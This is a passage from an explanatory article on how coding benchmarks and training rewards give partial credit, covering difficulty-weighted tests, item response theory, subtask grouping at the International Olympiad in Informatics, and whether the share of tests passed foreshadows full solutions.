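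The experiments don't isolate the effect of the weights. A model trained on solutions chosen this way scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% for one trained on unselected solutions, but the selection also includes the vote and the check on the other half of the tests. Measuring the weights' effect would require repeating the selection with every weight set to 1. The weights could do harm if the vote is wrong more often on large inputs, where slow candidates may time out. In a check on 500 real contest problems, the vote of eight solutions gave the right output for 94.7% of tests.

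For changes to existing projects, the important distinction is between fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. *CodeLift* (2026), which trains coding agents on repository tasks, describes a score that combines the pass rates of the two kinds, f and p, in a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2fp}{f+p}$$

An empty change scores 0 because it fixes no fail-to-pass tests, whereas it would score high if fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests were pooled. A change that fixes 7 of 10 fail-to-pass tests and breaks 1 of 90 pass-to-pass tests scores 0.82, which is generous given that three of the ten fail-to-pass tests still fail.

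### Weights from observed pass rates

Benchmark designers don't have to guess which tests are hard. They can run earlier programs on the suite and give more weight to tests that few of them pass. The simplest rule sets each weight to one minus the pass rate. In this example, one program is too slow for large inputs, and the other is fast but has a bug that affects two easy tests:

| Test | Earlier programs that pass | Weight | Slow program | Fast program with a bug |
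|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 80% | 0.2 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 40% | 0.6 | fail | pass |
| 5 | 10% | 0.9 | fail | pass |

The weights add up to 1.9. The slow program scores 0.4/1.9, or 21%, and the fast one scores 1.6/1.9, or 84%. Without weights, both score 60%.

Weighted scores also tend to be lower. The earlier programs in this example average 62% without weights and 35% with them, so a weighted average from one paper is not comparable with an unweighted average from another.

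The weights depend heavily on which programs set them. In the ten-test suite for the equal-groups task, the nearly finished program, the greedy program and the one that always prints YES all pass the same seven tests, and each fails a different one of the other three. Suppose the pool used to set the weights contains only copies of these three programs. The seven easy tests then have a weight of 0, and the weight of each remaining test is the proportion of the pool that fails it. The scores for two possible pools of ten are:

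| Pool | Nearly finished | Greedy | Always YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 greedy, 3 nearly finished, 1 always YES | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| 6 always YES, 3 greedy, 1 nearly finished | 90% | 70% | 40% |

Both rows use the same programs and tests. With the first pool, the program that ignores its input gets the highest score because its mistake is the rarest. Pass-rate weights measure how common a mistake is, which may have little to do with how much work it takes to fix.

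*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests into easy, medium and hard by how often models of varying ability pass them. *CodeLift* adapts this method, using pass rates from changes written at four stages before the main training. Within each task, tests with pass rates below the 33rd percentile get a weight of 3, those at or above the 67th get 1, and the rest get 2. If a task has fewer than eight usable changes, every test gets a weight of 2, so the weighting has no effect.

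Because *CodeLift* ranks tests within a task, it can exaggerate small differences in difficulty. If three tests have pass rates of 95%, 94% and 93%, their weights are 1, 2 and 3, although they are almost equally hard. Under the one-minus rule, the weights would be 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07.

### When the hardest test is broken

A test with a wrong expected output looks hard, because correct programs fail it. Suppose test 5 in the example above is broken, and the 10% of earlier programs that pass it produce the same wrong output. A correct program passes the other four tests and scores 1.0/1.9, or 53%. A wrong program that passes tests 1, 4 and 5 scores 84%. If no earlier program had passed the broken test, its weight would be 1 and the correct program would score 50%.

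Limiting the range of weights reduces the damage. With *CodeLift*'s rule, the weights for the five tests are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3:

| Program | Equal weights | One minus pass rate | *CodeLift*'s weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes tests 1, 2 and 3 | 60% | 21% | 40% |
| Passes tests 1, 4 and 5 | 60% | 84% | 70% |
| Correct, but fails test 5 because it is broken | 80% | 53% | 70% |

Even with the limited range, the correct program only ties with one that fails two sound tests. Of the weightings in the table, only equal weights put the correct program first. Anyone who wants to use difficulty weights should therefore check the most heavily weighted tests by hand beforehand.

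Sound weights also go out of date. Suppose newer models still pass test 4 40% of the time, but their pass rates on tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 rise to 99%, 99%, 90% and 95%. The new weights for tests 1 to 5, based on these rates, are 0.01, 0.01, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.05. A program that fails only test 4 would have scored 68% with the old weights but scores 22% with the new ones. The maintainers of a benchmark can keep the old weights, which no longer reflect how hard the tests are, or update them and rescore every earlier program.

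*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this drift in the training of the model Qwen3-8B. Many tests that the model passed between 20% and 80% of the time at the start became easy during training. The paper's method, VeRPO, therefore recalculates the weights from the model's current programs. This suits training, which only compares programs written for the same problem at the same time, but a leaderboard has to compare models tested months apart.

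### Many easy tests can outweigh a few hard ones

Giving hard tests more weight doesn't guarantee that they have more influence than easy ones, because there may be far fewer of them. Before training Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured how often it passed each test on TACO, a set of contest problems. On 53% of the problems, more than nine-tenths of the tests were ones it already passed over 80% of the time.

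Suppose a suite has 90 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 90%, and 10 hard tests, each with a pass rate of 20%. Under the one-minus rule, each hard test has a weight of 0.8, eight times the 0.1 given to an easy one. But the easy tests total 9 and the hard ones total 8, so a program that passes all the easy tests and none of the hard ones still scores 53%.

VeRPO corrects for this by dividing each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with similar pass rates. Its initial weights follow an exponential curve, but the correction works the same way when the weights are one minus the pass rate. In the example, the 90 easy tests now have a total weight of 0.1 and the 10 hard tests have a total weight of 0.8, so the same program scores 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

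This correction doesn't solve the problem of overlapping tests, because tests with the same pass rate can check different things. If 30% of programs handle an empty list and 30% handle a very large one, the correction treats the two tests as near-duplicates even if different programs pass them.

The correction can also make a broken test more harmful when the score is used in a benchmark. If a test that no program passes is added to the suite of 100, a correct program scores 17/18, or 94%, under the one-minus rule alone. With the correction, the broken test keeps its full weight of 1 because no other test has a similar pass rate, while the 100 sound tests share a total weight of 0.9, so the correct program's score drops to 47%. This wouldn't matter in VeRPO's training, since a test that no program passes adds nothing to any program's reward.

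### What item response theory does with difficulty

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It uses many people's answers to estimate each person's ability and the properties of each question at the same time. Researchers can apply it to code by treating programs as the people and tests as the questions.

Forišek (2009), in *Using Item Response Theory to Rate (not only) Programmers*, uses the two-parameter model to rate contestants. It gives the probability that someone with ability θ solves a task as

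$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The difficulty b is the ability at which a program has a 50% chance of passing the test. The discrimination a determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. For a test with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a program with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing. With a discrimination of 3, the chance is 95%, so the test separates weak programs from strong ones more sharply.

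To estimate a program's ability, the model calculates how probable its pattern of passes and failures would be at each value of θ, then picks the value that makes the pattern most probable. If $s_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the probability of the whole pattern is the product

$$L(\theta) = \prod_i P_i(\theta)^{s_i}\,\bigl(1 - P_i(\theta)\bigr)^{1 - s_i}$$

Normally nobody knows a and b in advance. Forišek's program starts with rough values, estimates the abilities, uses them to re-estimate a and b for each task, and repeats this until the estimates stabilize.

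One might expect the model to give more credit for hard tests, but it doesn't. Taking the logarithm of L shows that the program's results affect the estimate of θ only through the sum

$$a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots + a_C s_C$$

Each pass is therefore weighted by the test's discrimination. Difficulty doesn't appear in the sum, but it affects the ability that corresponds to a given total. If a program passes a hard test and fails an easy one, the failure counts in the model as evidence of low ability and offsets the surprising pass.

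The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, assumes that every test discriminates equally well. Hubwieser, Krugel and colleagues point out in *Empirical Definition of Object-oriented Programming Competencies* that the ability estimate in this model depends only on how many answers are correct, not which ones. The model therefore ranks programs exactly as the unweighted share does.

Suppose five tests have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. One program passes the three easiest, and another passes the easiest and the two hardest. These are their estimated abilities under three assumptions about discrimination:

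| Discrimination of the tests | Passes tests 1, 2 and 3 | Passes tests 1, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 for tests 4 and 5, 1 for the rest | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| 2 for tests 2 and 3, 1 for the rest | 0.61 | −0.54 |

The program that passes the hard tests scores higher only if those tests discriminate better than the easier tests it fails, and it scores lower if they discriminate worse.

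This makes the model safer than pass-rate weights when a test is broken. If the programs that pass a test are mostly worse than those that fail it, the test's estimated discrimination is negative, and passing it lowers a program's estimated ability. Forišek allows slightly negative values but warns that many of them usually mean the results are unrelated to the ability being measured. If no program passes a test, its estimated difficulty can be extremely high, and failing it then barely lowers a correct program's estimated ability.

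The model can also show how much each test contributes to the precision of an ability estimate. For one test, this is

$$a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P(\theta)\bigr)$$

which is highest when the program has a 50% chance of passing. When the chance is only 1%, it takes about 25 tests with the same discrimination to provide as much information as one test at 50%. A suite of very hard tests is therefore a poor way to compare weak models, however much weight those tests have.

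The model fits coding tests badly in two ways. In the model, the chance of success falls to zero as ability falls, but a program that always prints YES passes every test whose correct answer is YES. Also, a program that passes every test has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes its results more probable. Forišek solves a similar problem in his ratings by limiting abilities to a fixed range.

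### Where has anyone applied it to code?

Cormack, Vasiga and Kemkes (2006), in *Objective Scoring for Computing Competition Tasks*, came closest to applying item response theory to individual tests. They used it to measure how well scores from the automatic tests, separately and in combination, reflected contestants' achievement. They were responding to a dispute over whether contests like the International Olympiad in Informatics should give partial credit to programs that fail some tests. According to Forišek, they analysed the 2005 olympiad, including the effect of the proportion of easy and hard tests, and suggested scoring methods that better distinguish between contestants. The results are for human contestants, and AI models may make different mistakes.

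Forišek's items are whole contest tasks, while Hubwieser and colleagues break programming assignments into subtasks. Their project has collected 48,000 automatically graded solutions from lectures with more than 11,000 students. They look for sets of subtasks that depend on one skill, such as implementing a binary search tree (a data structure for fast lookup). If success on one subtask is only weakly related to success on the others, that subtask may require a different skill, and a single ability score would be misleading. A unit test that checks error messages could cause the same problem in a suite that mostly checks an algorithm.

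Hubwieser and colleagues say that this kind of research needs several hundred participants. An AI model can easily write several hundred programs for a task, but if most of them contain the same few mistakes, they provide much less information than several hundred programs with more varied mistakes would.

The grading rule can also change how well a question discriminates. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to students' answers to questions about code under two grading rules. Three questions discriminated better under a rule called "One Attempt" than under one called "Robustness", two of them by a large margin. Discrimination values calculated with one grading rule may therefore be wrong for another.

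### Why overlapping tests mislead the model

The formula for L multiplies the probabilities of the individual test results. This is correct only if the results are independent among programs of the same ability, and the results of overlapping tests aren't.

The model can reproduce the distortion in the unweighted share, as it does for the suite with seven tests for one behaviour and one test for each of three others. If all ten tests have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the estimated ability is the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. A program that gets only the seven-test behaviour wrong passes 3 tests and has an estimated ability of −0.85, while a program that gets only one of the others wrong passes 9 and has an estimated ability of 2.20. With one test per behaviour, both programs would pass 3 of 4 tests and have an estimated ability of 1.10.

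In practice, the model also has to estimate discrimination, which can make the distortion worse. If seven tests for one behaviour always agree, the model can give them high discrimination, so that its ability score measures that behaviour. It would also understate the uncertainty in the score, because it counts the same evidence seven times. Researchers can avoid this by removing duplicate tests first, or by treating all the tests for one behaviour as a single item, much as contests do with subtasks.

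### Do weighted scores predict correctness better?

The best evidence on weighting tests comes from training experiments, in which researchers reward a model according to its score and then measure how often it writes fully correct programs. This evidence is indirect, because a score could rank programs well and still be a poor reward.

Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with three different rewards and tested it on 403 problems:

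| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share weighted by difficulty | 40.4% | 55.3% |

Difficulty weights didn't improve on the unweighted share, and neither form of partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward by a meaningful amount.

Wang and colleagues got more mixed results with Qwen3-8B, which had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. These are the percentages of problems it solved after training with each reward:

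| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 91.23 | 60.91 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Share of tests passed | 91.69 | 59.45 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 91.46 | 59.78 | 41.55 | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| Weighted and corrected for number | 92.31 | 62.12 | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |

Compared with the unweighted share, difficulty weights raised scores by almost 6 points on Codeforces problems, lowered them by about 2 points on BigCodeBench Hard and made little difference elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say that both rewards did worse than all-or-nothing scoring, especially on the harder benchmarks. On Codeforces, however, the difficulty-weighted reward did 3.6 points better than all-or-nothing scoring. Adding the correction for the number of similar tests gave the best result on all five benchmarks.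 This suggests that the uneven number of easy and hard tests was a bigger problem than the lack of difficulty weights.

Li and colleagues also checked more directly whether the unweighted share identifies programs that are close to correct. They took 392 problems for which a model had written only failing programs, and had DeepSeek-R1 compare each program with a correct solution. It classified some as fixable with small changes and others as having a deeper fault, such as the wrong algorithm or a method that was too slow. On 116 (36%) of the 318 problems with programs of both kinds, the highest-scoring program with a deeper fault passed more tests than the highest-scoring fixable one.

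In one of their examples, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided, which produces enormous numbers. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Weighting tests by difficulty would probably lower the first program's score, since the tests it failed were the demanding ones. But the weights could put the second program ahead only if it passed at least one test that the first failed.

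The labels aren't perfect, since they come from an AI model, and a program that uses a different algorithm from the reference could still be easy to finish. Li and colleagues report the 116 misrankings only for the unweighted share. Recalculating that number on the same 318 problems with difficulty weights would still show whether the weights make the score a better guide to which programs are nearly correct.

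## Should credit be given only for whole groups of tests?

Weights change how much each test counts, but a program still earns its credit one test at a time. A benchmark can instead sort the tests into groups and award a group's points only if the program passes every test in it. Suppose group g has weight $w_g$, the weights add up to 1, and $s_k$ is 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one. Then

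$$\text{group score} = \sum_g \Bigl( w_g \prod_{k \in g} s_k \Bigr)$$

Giving credit only for whole groups of tests produces the strict score when all the tests are in one group, and the share of tests passed when each test is its own group and the groups have equal weights.

### What grouping does to guesses and repeated tests

Take the three faulty programs for the earlier task of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. Suppose the suite has ten tests in two groups:

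- Short lists, worth 40 points: 5, 5; 1, 1, 2; 3, 4, 7; 1, 2, 3; the empty list; and 1, 2, 2, where the answer is NO.
- Longer lists, worth 60 points: 1, 1, 1, 1; 2, 2, 4, 4; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2; and 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, where the answer is NO.

| Program | Tests it fails | Share of tests passed | Group points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | The empty list | 90% | 60 |
| Greedy | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 90% | 40 |
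| Always YES | 1, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 80% | 0 |

The program that ignores its input drops from 80% to zero. On average, one that picked YES or NO at random would pass half the tests but earn only about 4 of the 100 points, because it would have to guess all six answers correctly to get credit for the first group and all four for the second.

This works only because each group has a test with the answer NO. If the answer were YES for all the longer lists, the program that always prints YES would earn 60 points and outscore the greedy one.

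Grouping also removes the influence of repeated tests. If someone adds 90 more short lists that the greedy program handles correctly, its share of tests passed rises from 90% to 99%, but its grouped score stays at 40 points. The earlier suite had seven tests for one of its four behaviours. If each behaviour were one equally weighted group, any program with a single faulty behaviour would score 75%.

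### How the olympiad came to use subtasks

The International Olympiad in Informatics has tried several kinds of partial credit. According to *20 Years of IOI Competition Tasks* (Verhoeff, 2009), contestants at the first olympiad, in 1989, had a single task with three parts, worth up to 10, 40 and 40 points. Another 10 points were for getting any results and for things like good programming style. An evaluator ran each program on the contestant's own computer and graded it by hand.

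In 1994 the organisers automated the grading so that every program would be treated the same. In an earlier year, one contestant's program had been left running overnight in the hope that it would produce an answer. Under the new system, scores depended only on secret tests, and contestants could earn partial credit by passing some of them.

Incorrect programs could score very well under this system. Forišek (2006), in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, searched the tasks from 2003 to 2005 for incorrect methods that were easy to find and write. On a 2004 task called Farmer, a greedy program earned over 90 of the 100 points. On Artemis, from the same year, a brute-force search that stopped just before the time limit earned 80. In most of the cases he found, contestants had submitted programs like these. He also knew of correct but slow programs that scored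 much less.

For some tasks, even better tests can't stop an incorrect program from passing many of them. One of Forišek's examples asks for the smallest number of colours that can fill a map so that no two neighbours match. The answer is never more than 4, and a program can easily recognise the maps that need only 1 or 2. If it flips a coin to choose between 3 and 4 for the rest, it should pass at least half the tests, whatever they are.

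The Polish national olympiad already divided its tests into sets and gave points only for passing every test in a set. When Poland hosted the IOI in 2005, the organisers scored several tasks this way. Verhoeff says the aim was to reduce the points contestants could collect by guessing and similar tricks. On the colouring task, the coin-flipper would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning any points from a set of ten of the harder maps.

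According to tcframe, a tool for preparing contest tests, the olympiad formally introduced subtasks in 2010. Each one is a version of the problem with its own limits on the input. In tcframe's example, a problem has two inputs, N and K. The first subtask fixes N at 1, the second fixes K at 1, and the third lets both go up to 100.

Erdősné Németh and Zsakó (2018), in *Grading Systems for Algorithmic Contests*, say that the IOI groups tests by how fast a method has to be or by an easier version of the problem. They accept this for well-prepared international contestants but want national contests to keep points for each test, because less experienced students should get some reward for everything they achieve. That argument is about encouraging students, so it carries little weight for a benchmark that only measures AI models.

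### AI systems with olympiad scores

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its strategy followed the scoring rule:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a version of the problem statement for each one, without the details of the others.
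2. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs it had generated, and ranked the groups.
4. It submitted the best-ranked programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full points.

The system scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

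Extra submissions help so much because the olympiad adds up the best results on each subtask, so the total can combine results from several programs. In this respect it is more like pass@k than the share of tests one program passes. OpenAI's later o3 model received the full problem statements, not split into subtasks, and scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem.

The 2025 olympiad problems have since become a benchmark. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) treats each subtask as a separate task, as OpenAI did. The six problems have between 2 and 12 subtasks each, so the steps between possible scores are much bigger on some problems than on others.

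*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports models' single-sample scores on these problems. The table compares three models on the olympiad and on two sets of contest problems with all-or-nothing scoring. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IOI 2025, subtask points | ICPC 2025, problems solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
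| Nemotron-3-Nano | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 37.2 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7 | 45.8 | 66.4 |

The models rank in the same order on all three. Even with partial credit, two of the three models score lower on the olympiad problems than on the all-or-nothing contests. But the problems differ, so the table can't show how much the scoring rule matters.

Olympiad scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. With a single sample, Nemotron-Cascade 2 gets about 223 points, roughly half the 439.28 that its developers reported. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the systems had similar numbers of attempts and submissions.

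### Grouping tests by requirement

Software tasks have lists of requirements, though they rarely have natural limits like "N is at most 100". FeatureLoop, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, has 209 requirement groups across its 61 tasks. In a task on the drawing tool Excalidraw, one group checks that a menu can create a new shape and connect it to the old one. Later groups cover requests such as rerouting the connectors when the user drags a shape.

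Before accepting a group, the benchmark's builders confirm that its checks fail on a reference version without the new behaviour and pass on the next version. An agent therefore shouldn't get credit for behaviour the project already had.

The benchmark's partial score, NodeCredit, is the share of a task's groups that pass. Its strict score, StrictPass, requires every group and the project's original tests to pass. The next table shows both scores for agents that received new requests and reports of their mistakes as they worked. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average NodeCredit on the tasks that failed StrictPass.

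| Model | StrictPass | NodeCredit | NodeCredit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 82.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.5% | 86.5% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.5% | 84.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 79.3% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | 63.9% | 70.3% | 18% |
| Hy3 | 36.1% | 50.1% | 22% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all completed 43 tasks, but their NodeCredit differs by up to 7 points. Much of this difference is probably due to why their runs failed. Build or runtime errors were the main cause of a third of Sol's failed runs, but none of V4.1 Flash's. Across all 12 models in the study, 65 of the 69 runs that failed because of these errors passed no group of tests, while 58 of the 70 that failed because of wrong behaviour still earned some credit.

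A low NodeCredit may mean only that the code doesn't run, and grouping the tests doesn't help with this. The differences between the top models are also small for a benchmark of 61 tasks. V4.1 Flash's lead of 7.2 points over Sol equals about 4.4 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed only one more task than either of them.

### Three pass rates for the same code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, group tests by their purpose and don't add up points. An agent starts a program from scratch and then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. The 36 problems have 196 of these stages, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint has up to four kinds of test:

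- Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example.
- Error tests check how the program handles failures.
- Functionality tests are hidden tests that check correctness more thoroughly.
- Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

A checkpoint counts towards the core rate if the code passes all the core tests, towards the isolated rate if it passes all the tests other than regression tests, and towards the strict rate only if it passes every test. Orlanski and colleagues added the core and isolated rates because an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail the strict check, even if the newer code works.

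These are the percentages for some recent models on the leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*:

| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.92 | 32.14 | 14.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.39 | 31.63 | 16.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 73.98 | 29.59 | 14.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.45 | 27.55 | 13.27 |

Any code that meets the strict standard also meets the other two, so subtracting the rates shows where a model fails. Sol's code passed every test at 28 of the 196 checkpoints. At another 35, it passed all the new tests but not all the old ones. At 76, it passed the core tests but failed an error or functionality test, and at the remaining 57, it didn't pass the core tests. An average over all the tests wouldn't show that at more than a third of the checkpoints, the main features worked but the details had mistakes.

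(The leaderboard describes the strict rate slightly differently, as requiring the agent to have solved all the earlier checkpoints too. By the paper's definition, an agent could fix an old mistake later and still pass.)

Each of the three rates has a different leader. But Sol leads Astra by only one checkpoint on the isolated rate, and Astra leads Sol by only four on the strict rate. Checkpoints in the same problem build on the same code, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 196 independent results.

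### One bad test can cost a whole group

Suppose a suite has 100 tests in ten equal groups, and one test is wrong. A correct program gets 99% by the share of tests passed, 90% by groups and 0 by the strict score. With ten wrong tests, its share is 90%, and its group score ranges from 90% if they are all in one group to 0 if there is one in each group.

In the earlier pylint example, one unstated function name makes a whole file of tests fail. Grouping can help here, because if that file is one group among several, a correct program loses only that group's points.

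Small mistakes in the program have the same effect as bad tests. Forišek warned in 2006 that a minor bug could hurt a contestant even more under the Polish system than before. Erdősné Németh and Zsakó ask whether a perfect but extremely slow program should beat a fast one that misses a single special case and gets 0. Allowing a few failures, for example by counting a group as passed at 95% of its tests, would reduce this effect, but some programs with real bugs would then pass groups too.

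Forišek suggested requiring every program to pass about ten small tests before it could earn points from a second set of 20 or more tests of various sizes. A program could crash or run out of time on large inputs, but any wrong answer would disqualify it. This rule would separate slow programs from wrong ones, which an ordinary test group doesn't do. However, the nearly finished program above would do badly, because it would fail a small test by crashing on the empty list.

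Grouping tests cannot catch an error that none of the tests exposes. Forišek also describes a method for finding one text inside another that compares short numerical fingerprints and never checks the letters. The method is incorrect, but it fails so rarely that it would almost certainly earn full points under any of these rules.

### Few groups give a coarse score

A solution to a task with two equal groups can score only 0, 50% or 100%. In FeatureLoop, 33 of the 61 tasks have exactly two groups, so they can show only one level of partial progress. That is still better than the median SWE-bench task, which can't show any.

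If the groups are large, weak models would all score close to zero on a very hard benchmark, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve. For example, a program with a 90% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests would have only about a 0.5% chance of earning the group's points.

The number of tests per group also varies within a benchmark. FeatureLoop's Excalidraw task has 32 checks in six groups, while its task on the web library Material UI has seven checks in seven groups. On the Material UI task, NodeCredit therefore equals the share of checks passed.

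### Who decides the groups?

In the example with the lists of numbers, the nearly finished program scores 60 points and the greedy one scores 40. If the short lists were worth 60 points and the longer ones 40, the greedy program would score higher. You can't tell from the tests alone which split is right.

The olympiad puts a lot of work into this decision. When choosing problems, its International Scientific Committee (ISC) considers how many varied subtasks each one allows. Schrijvers (2026) describes how the people preparing a problem may recalibrate its subtasks over several rounds of review, and how much effort the test data and scoring schemes take. This work is easier for an olympiad, which has six problems a year, than for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

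*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) divides each of 396 tasks into three to six weighted subtasks. In one task, an agent has to fix code that sends too many queries to a database. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the test suite 0.20. An agent could therefore score 0.80 with code that fails its tests. Someone who cares mainly about working code would probably choose very different weights.

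If benchmark builders publish the result of every test, other researchers can regroup the tests or change the weights without running any program again. They can then check whether the models still rank in the same order.

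## Does the share passed rise before full passes appear?

On a very hard benchmark, the strict score, which counts only full passes, can stay at zero while models get steadily better. If the share of tests passed rises in the meantime, researchers could treat the rise as an early sign that full passes are coming. This works only if models with higher shares also reach full passes sooner. The rise would be misleading if, for example, the share reached 85% and stayed there without any full passes appearing.

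Researchers have argued about the same problem in language models in general. Some think new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and others think the abilities only seem sudden because of how people score the models.

### Can the scoring rule make progress look sudden?

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that these apparent jumps in ability come mainly from the choice of score.

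Their argument starts with a model's error in predicting the next token, which tends to fall smoothly as models get larger. Suppose the error of a model with N parameters is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

which also changes smoothly. If an answer has L tokens, the chance of getting them all right is roughly $p^L$, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). Here are both scores for a sum with a five-digit answer, with one token per digit:

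| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates one of its four mistakes but still almost never gets the whole answer right. Between the third row and the last, fully correct answers go from rare to normal. Someone who looked only at the middle column would think the model had suddenly learned to add. For code, the middle column corresponds to the strict score and the last column to the share of tests failed.

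Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, which had seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly. The jump appeared when they counted only fully correct answers, but the same outputs showed gradual improvement when scored by the number of wrong tokens. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the right one. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable score, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such models.

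The researchers found a second cause, too few test questions. When they generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on complete answers. A coding benchmark can also have too few tasks to detect a low success rate. With 200 tasks and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 0.5%. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving each task would score zero about two times in three, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Researchers can therefore look for early progress without partial credit by giving the model more attempts, as OpenAI did with Codex on the APPS competition problems.

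The formula $p^L$ assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but find that the formula still matches the claimed jumps reasonably well. Independence is a much worse assumption for the tests in a suite, because one fault often makes many of them fail at once.

### Some gains stay sudden under a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the main reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the results against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, rather than against model size.

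On eight of the sets, such as trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU, an exam set with four options per question, accuracy stayed around 25% until then, when it began to rise.

Accuracy gives no partial credit on a multiple-choice question, so the scoring could have caused this pattern too. Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets using the probability the model gave to the right option, which can change by any amount. That probability also stayed flat and then turned upward at the same point. So a smooth score may give no warning before an ability begins to appear.

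Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It improved before the threshold, but they say this doesn't always mean the model is better at the task. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one random option out of four has an expected Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though it is no better than chance at picking the right answer. Similarly, the share of tests passed can rise when a model learns to print YES or NO in the right format, even if it hasn't become better at solving the problem.

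These results are for exams and maths, and Du and colleagues don't report the same check for code. The scores they report also started rising late, but then rose gradually rather than jumping. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. In some cases, whether the same kind of model gains an ability depends on the random starting point of its training. The survey also describes two models with the same loss (average prediction error) but very different abilities, so loss isn't a safe guide either.

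A jump in a strict score seems to be weak evidence of a jump in ability, and it seems sensible to test a smoother score on each kind of task before relying on it as a warning sign. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact-match scores where possible and looking at easy and hard tasks separately, since mixing them can create an apparent threshold.

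### ProgramBench when every model scored zero

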